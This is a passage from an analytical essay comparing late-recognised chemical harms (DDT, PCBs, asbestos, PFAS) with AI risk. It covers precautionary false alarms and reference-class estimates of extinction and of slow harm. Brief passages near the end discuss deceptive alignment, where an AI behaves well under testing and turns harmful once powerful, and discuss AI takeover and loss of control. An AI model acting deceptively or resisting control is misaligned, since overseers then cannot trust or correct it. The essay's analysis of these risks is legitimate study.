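That committee has never considered most chemicals, because nobody has looked for them in the environment. *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, a survey of 50 years of scientific literature, found that researchers had made environmental measurements of 5.1 percent of the substances on the American inventory, 7.5 percent of those on the Chinese and 9.4 percent of those on the European. The Chinese inventory also contains 6,916 substances that screening based on Western lists would miss, because they appear on neither the North American nor the European lists (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *Screening new persistent and bioaccumulative organics in China's inventory of industrial chemicals*).

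If all four materials had gone into mass use in 2000, and public evidence against each had taken as long to appear as it really did, by 2026 the public would know about the harms of DDT but still think well of the other three. Chemists now have much better instruments, so a new chemical like PCBs would probably come to light sooner. But cancers take decades to develop, and better instruments do little to shorten that delay.

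The screening results are less clearly a minimum, because they can err in either direction. They probably overstate the danger. A chemical that lasts and accumulates does no worldwide harm if factories make only a few kilograms of it or use it up in making something else. Blepp and colleagues found that most screening studies also ignored long-range transport, so some of the flagged chemicals would not meet the treaty's criteria. The predictions are also uncertain, and persistence contributed most of the uncertainty in the 2012 count.

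The screens also miss some harmful chemicals. The software usually assesses the chemical as sold, not breakdown products such as DDE. The standard way to predict accumulation is to estimate how readily a chemical dissolves in fat. That works for DDT and PCBs, but PFOS binds mainly to proteins in blood and liver. A screen designed around the pollutants known in 1965 would therefore have missed PFOS, one of the worst pollutants of 2001. The 3 percent is best read as the share of chemicals that deserve a closer look, and nobody knows what fraction of them would prove harmful.

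### Has chemistry already crossed a planetary limit?

Some scientists treat this ignorance as a danger in itself. In 2022 Linn Persson and thirteen colleagues concluded that humanity had left the safe zone for "novel entities", a term for synthetic chemicals, plastics and other things new to the planet. Scientists had left this planetary boundary undefined in 2009, and Persson's group still gave no figure for how much pollution the Earth can take. The group argued that companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than governments could assess or monitor them. World chemical production nearly doubled between 2000 and 2017, to about 2.3 billion tonnes a year.

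In 2023 a larger group working on planetary boundaries quantified this by setting the limit at zero, meaning that no synthetic chemical should enter the environment without adequate safety testing. By that definition the world had crossed the limit long before the group set it, and a single untested dye would cross it even if the dye were harmless.

In 2012 Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre, had already argued that several of the boundaries, chemical pollution among them, had no global threshold at which the Earth would start to behave differently. The objection fits the 2022 claim well, because plastics and pesticides harm different things in different places and nobody has found a combined amount at which the damage suddenly gets worse. Defenders can reply that scientists didn't know the ozone layer's limit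 until they had nearly passed it, and that waiting for a measured threshold would repeat the mistake.

That is a reasonable argument for more testing. But the finding announced in 2022 was about inadequate oversight, so it isn't evidence of how often chemicals do harm or proof that chemistry has already endangered the planet.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A regulator needs to know the number of false alarms as well as the number of failures, since a rule that flags every suspicious chemical would have caught PCBs but might also have deprived people of many harmless products. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume of case histories, the editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples for the 2013 volume and reported what they found in *The precautionary principle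 and false alarms*.

They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it passed two tests. First, regulators had to have taken mandatory action against a suspected risk, not just issued a warning or started a research programme. Second, later evidence had to show with "high confidence", which they took to mean at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as WHO, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles.

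The counts in this table come from adding up their published list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critic considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
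| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four materials were on the critics' lists. Hansen and Tickner classed DDT, PCBs and asbestos in schools as real risks. They classed asbestos in hair dryers as an alarm that led to no regulation, and the health effects of Teflon as undecided.

The four genuine false alarms were a varied group:

- **Swine flu.** In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials noticed an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and stopped. By mid-December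 doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came.
- **Saccharin.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on foods containing it. Scientists later worked out that the mechanism was peculiar to rats.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved little else until the 1980s. A WHO review in 1981 found the treatment safe for consumers at ordinary doses.
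- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After this fungus damaged the American crop in 1970, the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more corn in 1971 to make up for a second bad year. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

Only saccharin was an alarm about a chemical. Swine flu and corn blight were natural threats, and officials responded with additional measures rather than bans, so these cases have little to do with the worry that precaution stifles new technology. Saccharin and irradiation fit that worry much better, though neither mistake seems to have done much harm, since shoppers could still buy saccharin and food companies had other ways of killing germs.

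### Cox's objection

The 88 cases first appeared in a 2007 journal article. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox approved of the project but objected to how Hansen's team had classified the cases. He thought the team's criteria classed many uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had shown any harm. The team had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as known causes. It had also counted an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was a real danger to them. Cox argued that a researcher using criteria like these would find few false alarms even if there were many.

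Hansen and colleagues published a response the same year. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that sorting the cases involves judgment and that other researchers might sort some differently. They answer that they have published the definitions and the full list so that anyone can repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases their main finding should hold despite some disagreement.

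Parts of the list support Cox. Homocysteine, a substance in the blood, is listed as a real cause of heart disease, but by 2006 large trials had found that lowering it with vitamins didn't prevent heart attacks. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is also listed as a real risk, though controlled tests have not consistently reproduced the reactions people report. So is the contamination at Times Beach, a Missouri town that the government bought out and emptied in the 1980s because of dioxin in its soil. In 1991 Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended the evacuation, said that it had probably been unnecessary.

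Some of the list's mistakes go the other way. It calls BSE (mad cow disease) undecided, but by 2013 the human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain. Since then, the case against some undecided items has become stronger and the case against others weaker. IARC's 2023 evaluation of PFOA counts against Teflon, while a 2024 review for WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

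The undecided cases affect the result more than any single error does. Hansen and Tickner required strong evidence of safety before they would call an alarm false, and such evidence is hard to obtain. They note that IARC had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the list would contain 36 false alarms, or 41 percent, and somewhat fewer if regulators had not acted in all of them. The true figure is presumably well below that, but their conclusion that false alarms are rare depends on how the undecided cases turn out.

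### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The 88 cases are accusations that critics thought worth publishing, and in 11 of them regulators hadn't acted. Four in 88, about 5 percent, is therefore not the share of precautionary rules that prove unnecessary. Working out that share would require a list of all the occasions when regulators acted on a suspicion.

Nobody knows whether the real rate is higher or lower. Critics write about famous cases and ignore both needless limits on obscure solvents, which would make the real rate higher, and the many rules that nobody disputes, which would make it lower. If regulators had made 1,000 precautionary rules, critics might have found the same four needless ones whether there were 100 or only four.

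False alarms also tend to go undetected. When a government bans a chemical, companies stop paying for studies and people stop being exposed, so evidence that it was harmless may never appear. This weakens Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that people quickly notice over-regulation. Even saccharin, which was far better studied than most products because millions of people kept eating it, carried a warning label until 2000.

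The definition also leaves out what many critics mean by over-regulation. They often accept that a risk exists but think it too small to justify the cost. The judges who struck down the 1989 American asbestos ban, for example, objected to its cost per life saved. A rule like that could cost more than its benefits justify and still be excluded from the four.

For similar reasons, the evidence doesn't support the chapter's claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. The agency chose the cases in its two volumes because warnings had been missed, and the critics chose alarms they thought were false. Comparing these hand-picked lists can't show which mistake regulators make more often. The 88 cases do show that critics' claims of false alarm need checking, since at least some of the hazards they dismissed were plainly real.

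### Wildavsky's case against the scares

The most thoughtful of those critics was Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. He had his students check environmental scares against the original studies. The resulting book, *But Is It True?*, appeared in 1995, two years after his death, and concluded that most of the scares rested on weak evidence or none.

His case starts with the dose. Chemists can detect ever smaller traces of a substance, so they find contamination in more places even if only their instruments have changed. Toxicologists often give rats the largest dose they can tolerate. Such doses can injure tissue, and the extra cell division that repairs it can cause tumours. The biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleague Lois Gold found that about half of all the chemicals tested this way caused cancer in rodents, and that natural chemicals did so about as often as synthetic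 ones. A positive result in such a test is therefore little evidence of the risk from a trace in food.

Wildavsky also considered the harm that caution can do. A ban takes away a known benefit, and money spent on a tiny risk can't be spent on a large one. Richer societies are usually healthier, so he thought expensive rules could cause more deaths than they prevented. Since nobody can foresee which products will cause trouble, he preferred trial and error, in which people try things, watch for damage and correct it. This resembles the emphasis on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*.

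Later findings have supported some of his verdicts. One of his cases was the cranberry scare of 1959, when a cabinet secretary warned Americans shortly before Thanksgiving that some of the crop contained a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumours in rats. IARC concluded in 2001 that the mechanism behind those tumours didn't apply to people. Hansen and Tickner had listed the case as undecided.

The results for the four materials are mixed. Wildavsky was right that DDT was valuable against malaria and that the evidence of it causing cancer in people was thin. That evidence remains disputed. But a verdict based mainly on human health leaves out the best-established harm, the thinning of birds' eggshells, which feeding experiments had shown more than twenty years before he wrote.

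His doubts about PCBs have held up less well. In 1995 a sceptic could fairly blame furans for the cooking-oil poisonings and say that nobody had shown harm at ordinary levels. The Jacobsons published their disputed findings on children's IQ in 1996. IARC classed PCBs as carcinogenic to humans in 2013, mainly because of melanoma, and the forecast for killer whales was published in 2018.

Wildavsky's complaint about asbestos concerned schools, not factories. He thought that classroom air contained very few fibres and that ripping out the material could release more. The EPA had also advised in 1990 that it was often better to leave undamaged asbestos in place. Leaving it there looks sound for an intact ceiling and is compatible with a ban on new asbestos, but a builder who drills into that ceiling thirty years later could still be exposed to fibres.

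Trial and error works when the errors show up while they are still small. It suits Wildavsky's favourite examples, because a cranberry grower can change weedkillers the next season, but not asbestos or PCBs, whose harm outlasts the bans by decades. His method of checking a scare against the published studies has a similar weakness, since it works only if the important studies have been published. In 1995, a reader who used it to check PFAS, which were not among his cases, would have missed the evidence that 3M and DuPont still had in their files.

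## What the four cases do to an estimate of AI risk

Four hand-picked failures can't supply a failure rate for technology in general, but they can still test each version of the clean-record argument.

### Which versions survive

The broadest version of the clean-record argument, that no general-purpose technology has done serious harm worldwide, is false. Asbestos is a counterexample, with an estimated 230,700 cancer deaths in 2023. Even if a single material doesn't count as a general-purpose technology, fossil fuels powered most of the technologies usually listed as general-purpose, and burning them has caused climate change.

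Refuting this version of the clean-record argument barely weakens the position of the best-known advocates of treating AI like electricity. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as job losses and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic ones. The refutation matters more in casual debate, where people often treat the absence of a disaster as the absence of harm.

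The middle version is that no technology has caused a global catastrophe, on the scale of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. The four cases weaken this version without clearly refuting it. The known financial costs, such as the European Commission's €440 billion for PFAS pollution, fall well short. Asbestos comes much closer on deaths. Even at half the 2023 rate, it would have killed more than two million people in the last twenty years, and people who breathe the fibres today could still be dying of mesothelioma in the 2060s. The middle version survives if a catastrophe has to happen quickly, but if deaths count however long they take to add up, asbestos may well refute it eventually.

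The cases also weaken the middle version by casting doubt on the other technologies that look clean. In 1990 almost anyone outside 3M and DuPont would have counted PFAS as clean. Some technologies counted as clean today may not be, so the count is probably too high.

The four cases do not weaken the narrowest version of the clean-record argument, that no technology has wiped out humanity. None of the four substances came close. Asbestos accounts for fewer than one in 200 deaths worldwide, and the world's population has more than tripled since 1945 while people absorbed traces of the other three. Other animals came closer to extinction. Peregrines vanished from much of their range, and several killer whale populations nearly disappeared in the 2018 simulations.

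The best evidence for optimism about AI and extinction is still that no invention has caused extinction before. The four cases don't change that record, but it supports less confidence than people tend to draw from it.

### An estimate from past inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to use the historical record to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than people would cause human extinction. This was a starting estimate, made before weighing arguments about AI itself. One of his reference classes contains past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, though none did.

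Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions gives a risk of zero, which is far too confident for a short list. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, a spread of belief about the rate before seeing any evidence, and let the evidence shift it. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, also called the Jeffreys prior. In effect, it adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record before the counting starts. If k of n inventions caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

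(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no extinctions, k is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(2 + 2n). The estimate is 50% before anyone has invented anything and 25% after one harmless invention. After nine, it is:

1 / (2 + 2 × 9) = 1/20 = 5%

This is his figure for the fifty years after an invention when he counts by category, with two inventions in separate categories only if neither made the other obsolete. His other two counts give 0.6% and 6.3%. The number of inventions behind each estimate in the table can be calculated from the formula.

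| What counts as one invention | Implied number of inventions | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest chance the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| A single threatening invention | About 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| A single invention, with the number inferred from today's emerging technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The last column shows how dangerous inventions could have been while still leaving a clean record one time in a hundred. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all nine would have been about 1%. A reader who wants to be 99% sure can therefore rule out only risks above 40% per category.

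The 5% also depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which adds one whole extinction and one whole survival, would give 1/11, or about 9%, for the same nine categories. Freitas-Groff expects the figures from past inventions to be too high and suggests that they might serve as an upper bound, because they ignore other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

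He also gives this reference class little weight in his overall estimate. He gives the most weight to what happened to other species when a much more capable one appeared, which produces an average of 6.7% over fifty years. One measure in that group is the share of large animal species that died out soon after people arrived, which is about half. He spreads that share over the other great apes, or over all primates, on the grounds that they are intelligent too and drove nothing extinct. Across all his reference classes, the starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He wrote in a discussion below the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that the exercise had lowered his estimate of extinction, though his final figures were still higher than these starting points.

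### From extinction to late-recognised harm

The same formula works for outcomes that have happened before. Freitas-Groff uses it to estimate how often a major invention transforms the world, which some have done. It can also estimate the chance of a worldwide harm that people recognise late, like the harms from the four materials.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that industrial chemistry is one of the nine categories, that it counts as one case of such harm, and that the other eight are clean. The estimate becomes:

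(1 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 15%

The extinction estimate stays at 5%, because chemistry adds no extinctions to the count. Counting fossil fuels as well, on the grounds that governments accepted the danger to the climate only after a century or more of heavy use, gives two cases in nine and an estimate of 25%. The choice of prior matters less when there is a case to count. Switching to the uniform prior raises the 15% estimate to 18%, but nearly doubles the extinction estimate.

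Freitas-Groff chose inventions that might have ended humanity, so they are a poor sample for measuring slow harm. A better list would contain widely used technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. The 15% figure is useful mainly for showing that one acknowledged failure can triple an estimate without changing the estimate for a different outcome.

Prescription drugs come closer to a fair sample, and Freitas-Groff includes them among his figures on defective products. He draws on a 2017 study of novel drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. About 32% had a safety problem that emerged after they went on sale, and 1.35% left the market because of one. The drugs were not chosen for having caused harm, and all of them had passed the trials required before sale. Harm is therefore often discovered late even where testing is compulsory, though most of the problems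 were not serious enough to end sales. Harm from drugs is also easier to trace than harm to wildlife, because doctors know which patients took a drug, while nobody in 1960 knew which falcons had eaten DDE.

### Counting industries, materials or compounds

The 15% depends on treating chemistry as a single case. Freitas-Groff's formula gives very different answers when someone counts the same history in other units.

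| Unit of counting | Cases of late-recognised worldwide harm | Size of the class | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry as one of nine categories | 1 | 9 | 15% |
| Four materials counted separately, beside the eight other categories | 4 | 12 | 35% |
| Four materials among about 50,000 chemicals in commerce | 4 | 50,000 | 0.009% |

The highest estimate is nearly 4,000 times the lowest. The middle row mixes units, a mistake that critics of the clean-record argument are prone to make. The other two rows are at least consistent.

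The same difficulty arises with cars, where people agree much more on what a defect is. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 58.5% of American car models have a recall within fifty years of production, but recalls cover only about 2% of the components in use. Both figures are reasonable, the first for someone deciding whether to expect a recall of a new model at some point, and the second for an engineer choosing a brake hose.

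What to count should depend on the question. A government asking whether AI as a whole will do slow harm somewhere should count whole technologies, but there are only a handful of cases, so its answer will be very uncertain. A hospital asking about one product should count products, and it can expect a low rate of slow harm.

The number of products links the two rates. Suppose that each AI product had the compound-level chance, 0.009%, of doing worldwide harm of this kind, and that companies released 10,000 of them. If their failures were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one did such harm. Real failures would not be independent, because many AI products run on the same few models. The calculation still shows why a defender can't apply the tiny rate for compounds to AI as a whole, and the chemical industry did produce PCBs despite that rate.

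### How much a clean year is worth

All the estimates so far assume that a clean record means no harm has occurred. If a harm can take decades to notice, a young technology's clean record is weaker evidence of safety, and a simple calculation shows how much weaker.

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of carrying a serious slow harm. If it does, suppose that people have the same chance of recognising the harm each year, with a median of 30 years, so that half of such harms come to light within that time. The chance that an existing harm is still hidden after t years is then:

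h = 2^(−t/30)

A technology can look clean because it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.8, or because it is harmful and nobody has noticed, which has a probability of 0.2 × h. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a technology with t clean years is harmful is:

P = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8)

After five clean years, h is 0.89 and P is 0.178/0.978, or about 18%, so the clean record has lowered the estimate by less than two percentage points. The table extends the calculation and adds a median of 10 years for comparison.

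| Clean years | Chance of a hidden harm if the median is 30 years | Chance of a hidden harm if the median is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 18% | 15% |
| 30 | 11% | 3% |
| 90 | 3% | 0.05% |

After ninety clean years the estimate falls to 3%, so electricity's long record deserves more trust than the record of anything introduced in the last decade.

The four cases give a rough range for the two medians, neither of which is a measurement. Public evidence of wide spread or harm appeared 17, 37, 51 and 51 years after mass use began, so a median of 30 years looks optimistic. The sample probably exaggerates the delay, since people remember these harms partly because they stayed hidden for so long. The first credible warnings came much sooner, after 1, 8, 11 and 19 years, so a median of 10 years roughly describes a society that believes the first warnings. In the table, such a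 society learns as much in 30 years as it otherwise would in 90.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of discovery understates the risk from young technologies whose harm has a long latency, as with asbestos. If a harm can't appear for the first twenty years, five clean years provide no evidence of safety and the estimate stays at 20%. Better instruments, by contrast, can make clean years stronger evidence, because they can raise the yearly chance of discovery over time.

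Delay also affects the reference class, because some harms in it may still be hidden. In the earlier illustration, eight categories counted as clean and chemistry did not. If those eight were each fifty years old, a slow harm in any one of them would have about a 31% chance of still being hidden. Allowing for that raises the estimate in the illustration from 15% to about 23%.

The 20% in this calculation describes uncertainty about a fact that is already fixed, because the technology either carries the harm or doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the same kind of uncertainty about the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course. Astronomers can answer that question in a few weeks, but epidemiologists might need half a century to find out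 whether an industrial material is harmful.

The delay calculation does not apply to sudden catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide collapse of power supplies, because people would notice them immediately. A year with no recorded catastrophe of this kind really was free of one, so the record supports about as much confidence as a plain count allows.

A plain count of years without observed harm is also less informative when the technology keeps changing. DDT was the same molecule in 1970 as in 1945, so each year of use added evidence about the same chemical. A year without observed harm from one generation of AI systems is weaker evidence about a more capable generation.

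In a mixed case, a hidden condition leads to a sudden event. One example is what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during testing and early use but turns harmful once it has enough power. The event would be obvious, but the condition might not be, and the delay calculation would apply to the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They think developers can detect deception with AI's help, since developers can examine the inside of a system.

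### Benefits and corrections

A defender of the clean-record argument could reply that the benefits of these materials outweighed the harms. That is probably true of DDT if we count only its effects on people, but it is much harder to believe of asbestos. Either way, it doesn't support the clean-record argument, because benefits don't lower the probability of a harm.

The four cases matter to someone deciding what to do about the probability of harm from AI. A rule strict enough to stop DDT in 1943 would have prevented its use against the typhus epidemic in Naples. Anyone who uses the four cases to argue for caution about AI has to count the benefits that caution would have given up. That loss may be smaller than it looks, because many uses of these materials, such as PCBs in copy paper, were worth little. A government that had restricted the large, low-value uses early would have kept most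 of the benefit.

A better reply is that societies noticed the harm and corrected course. Eagles recovered after the DDT ban, and PFOS in American blood fell by more than 80 percent. This is evidence for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Harms that build up slowly leave time to respond before they threaten everyone, which helps explain why the narrowest version of the argument still holds.

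In all four cases, the response came decades after mass use began. That was soon enough for most of the birds but too late for people who had breathed asbestos in the 1970s. Cars are perhaps the most encouraging precedent, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring people didn't consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility, and that safety standards took over a century to develop.

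Resilience also has to be built before it is needed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as potentially catastrophic ones. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and Britain's barely enforced asbestos rules support this.

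Societies' record of correcting chemical harms is no reassurance about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond, because people had a second chance in all four cases.

### Loss of control

Many people who worry about AI fear a system that pursues its own goals and resists attempts to stop it. DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS have no goals, and the materials themselves could not resist attempts to control them. The objection that slow chemical harms are not evidence about loss of control is therefore mostly correct, and the four cases are not a reason to raise an estimate of the risk of AI takeover.

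Some of the people who fear AI most would agree. Freitas-Groff lists the ability to act on goals as a reason to expect superhuman AI to do more damage than accidental risks. A commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* called such differences "overpowering" and worried that reference classes would create a false sense of security. If that commenter is right, the record of safe inventions should do little to ease concern about loss of control, and the record of harmful chemicals should not add to it.

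The four cases do bear on one step in the argument against worrying about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally and ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it controls anything important.

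The typhus campaign in Naples was a much larger trial of DDT. It provided good evidence about typhus and sudden poisoning but none about falcons, because nobody was looking at them. PFAS seemed safe through decades of everyday use in kitchens. A staged trial catches failures that appear quickly, at small scale, and in something the testers are measuring. The robot's disobedience is that kind of failure, but the chemical cases give reason to doubt that every important failure will be.

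On balance, the four cases weaken the claim that testing AI in stages will reveal the danger in time, but they do not show that the danger exists. The comparison with chemicals is limited because AI developers can run thousands of tests on a new version in a day, while toxicologists cannot speed up a disease like mesothelioma, which can take forty years to appear. However, a deceptive AI system would behave differently when it was being watched, which a chemical does not do.

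### Whether AI has a reference class at all

The last objection applies to every number above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain in more detail why they think AI risk has no useful reference class. They say a reference class is easy to find for coin tosses and car accidents and harder to find for political events, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even an unusual political event can belong to one. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, would have been one of many withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI a far harder case, because they think neither animal extinctions nor the Industrial Revolution helps anyone estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

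Forecasters disagree widely about the risk from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had a median of 0.38%.

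A good track record can't show who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. No test of this kind could decide between Freitas-Groff's figures of 0.6% and 5%.

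The table of counting units also supports their position. The same history gives estimates from 0.009% to 35% depending on the unit, and that range is too wide to base a law on.

But the objection weakens the clean-record argument more than it weakens the case against it. If no past technology resembles AI closely enough to support an estimate of its risk, then the fact that electricity didn't end the world can't support a low estimate. People contradict themselves when they say both that technology has always turned out fine and that AI is too new for comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this contradiction because they don't infer safety from past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, though, that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies.

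Freitas-Groff answers that reference classes are a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other arguments. He concedes that each side can pick its own examples, but he thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that seeing which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low figure is informative. Someone has to use the fate of other species to reach a high estimate of extinction risk, and has to count chemical compounds to reach a very low estimate of slow worldwide harm.

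The objection is also weaker for slow harm than for extinction. Widely used products that turn out to be harmful are common enough to count, as the drug approvals show, and some AI products will be more like those products than like a superintelligence. Even for catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insight. Someone who accepts their argument should discard both the 15% and the 5%, but can still learn from how long DuPont kept its rat studies in its files.

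## Whether AI's harms could be slow in the same way

Writers who compare AI with toxic materials usually have slow harm in mind. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) reports that Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared machine learning with asbestos at a medical conference in Boston on 18 June 2019. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Zittrain said it was already everywhere, though nobody had knowingly installed it. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre, quotes his warning about "latent bad effects that you might regret later".

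Zittrain gave two examples in Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020). Students at MIT had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software then identified it, with complete certainty, as guacamole. Researchers had also found that three commercial face-recognition programs were biased by sex and skin type. Outsiders found both faults by testing the software, without having to wait decades for results, so the examples are good evidence that AI can have hidden defects but poor evidence that its harms take decades to appear.

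The asbestos comparison works better for AI systems that are already installed. A hospital that builds a model into its records system may stop checking it, and its patients may gradually come to differ from the people whose data trained the model.

### Forever chemicals and plastics

Rob Bilott, the lawyer who obtained DuPont's papers on PFAS, discussed them on a podcast about AI in April 2025. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, concluded in its notes to the episode, *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), that people are bad at predicting and responding to slow, invisible harms. That is a fair reading of the PFAS history. The group also wrote that there is only one chance to get AI right before it becomes irreversibly entangled with society. The history supports this less well, because the fall in Americans' PFOS levels shows that even PFAS allowed a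 partial second chance.

Bilott had mentioned recent EPA rules that required tests on new chemicals before approval. Harris, Barcay and Raskin, who make the podcast, clarified that the Trump administration's EPA had announced it would roll them back. A country can adopt safeguards after a chemical disaster and later remove them.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* develops the comparison furthest. It predicts that some harms from AI will build up from low doses, in people whom nobody can identify individually, and that companies will keep much of the evidence to themselves. For example, a hiring program that ranks some applicants slightly lower every time can do as much damage as one that rejects an applicant outright, but is harder to notice.

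Suppose a ranking program lowers the chance of an interview from 10 to 9 percent for one group of applicants. Someone in that group who sends out a hundred applications would expect nine interviews instead of ten and could not tell the difference from bad luck. A researcher would need about 13,500 applications from each group to detect the gap reliably. An employer or software company might have that many on file.

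The essay recommends borrowing from environmental health, and in particular from the Red Book, a 1983 report on how the American government should assess risk. The Red Book has four steps, which apply to a chatbot designed as a companion as follows:

- **Hazard identification:** can heavy use make people lonelier?
- **Dose-response:** how does loneliness change with hours of use?
- **Exposure assessment:** how many hours do people spend?
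- **Risk characterization:** how much extra loneliness does this add up to?

Officials would then decide separately how much risk to accept. Dose is hard to define for a chatbot, because an hour of use is not a standard unit like a microgram. Two users have different conversations, and the company may change the model overnight. The essay concedes that small changes to a model can alter its safety, and that restricting a program that writes text raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

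It also observes that every analogy for AI is an argument about who should be in charge. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to want arms control, and people who compare it with electricity tend to want fewer restrictions. By the same reasoning, comparing AI with PFAS is an argument for putting public health agencies in charge, and readers should be as wary of that comparison as of the others.

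Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares the spread of AI to that of plastics, which began with billiard balls in the 1860s and by 1972 were turning up as debris in the Sargasso Sea. The article's most useful point about AI is that almost 65 percent of Americans don't recognise when they are using it, so shoppers can't put pressure on companies by avoiding products they distrust. It recommends rules that vary with the risk of each use, as in the EU's AI Act, and public education through libraries. The comparison is weak on harm, because widespread use of AI isn't yet evidence of damage, just as finding plastic in human blood isn't the same as finding a disease.

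The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, quoted in Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, compares AI to asbestos that companies are shovelling into society's walls and later generations will have to dig out. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, he also expects most of today's models to disappear when the investment boom ends, because nobody will be able to afford to run them. The two claims are compatible if the lasting damage is to organisations. A firm that replaces experienced staff with a program that does the job badly can quickly switch the program off, but the staff may have retired by then. The collapse he forecast had not happened by the autumn of 2026.

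### Chemistry's fast and deliberate harms

Chemistry has also caused harms that were fast and deliberate. In *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024), Andrew Miller draws a different lesson about AI from each of three products of industrial chemistry.

A laboratory spill in 1913 revealed what mustard gas does to skin. Armies were using it by 1917, and governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925. Miller compares mustard gas with AI systems that are plainly dangerous from the start, such as an automated designer of biological weapons, and recommends international agreements to stop them spreading. The precedent is less reassuring than his twelve-year timeline from discovery to ban suggests, because the 1925 agreement still allowed countries to possess chemical weapons. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in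 the 1980s.

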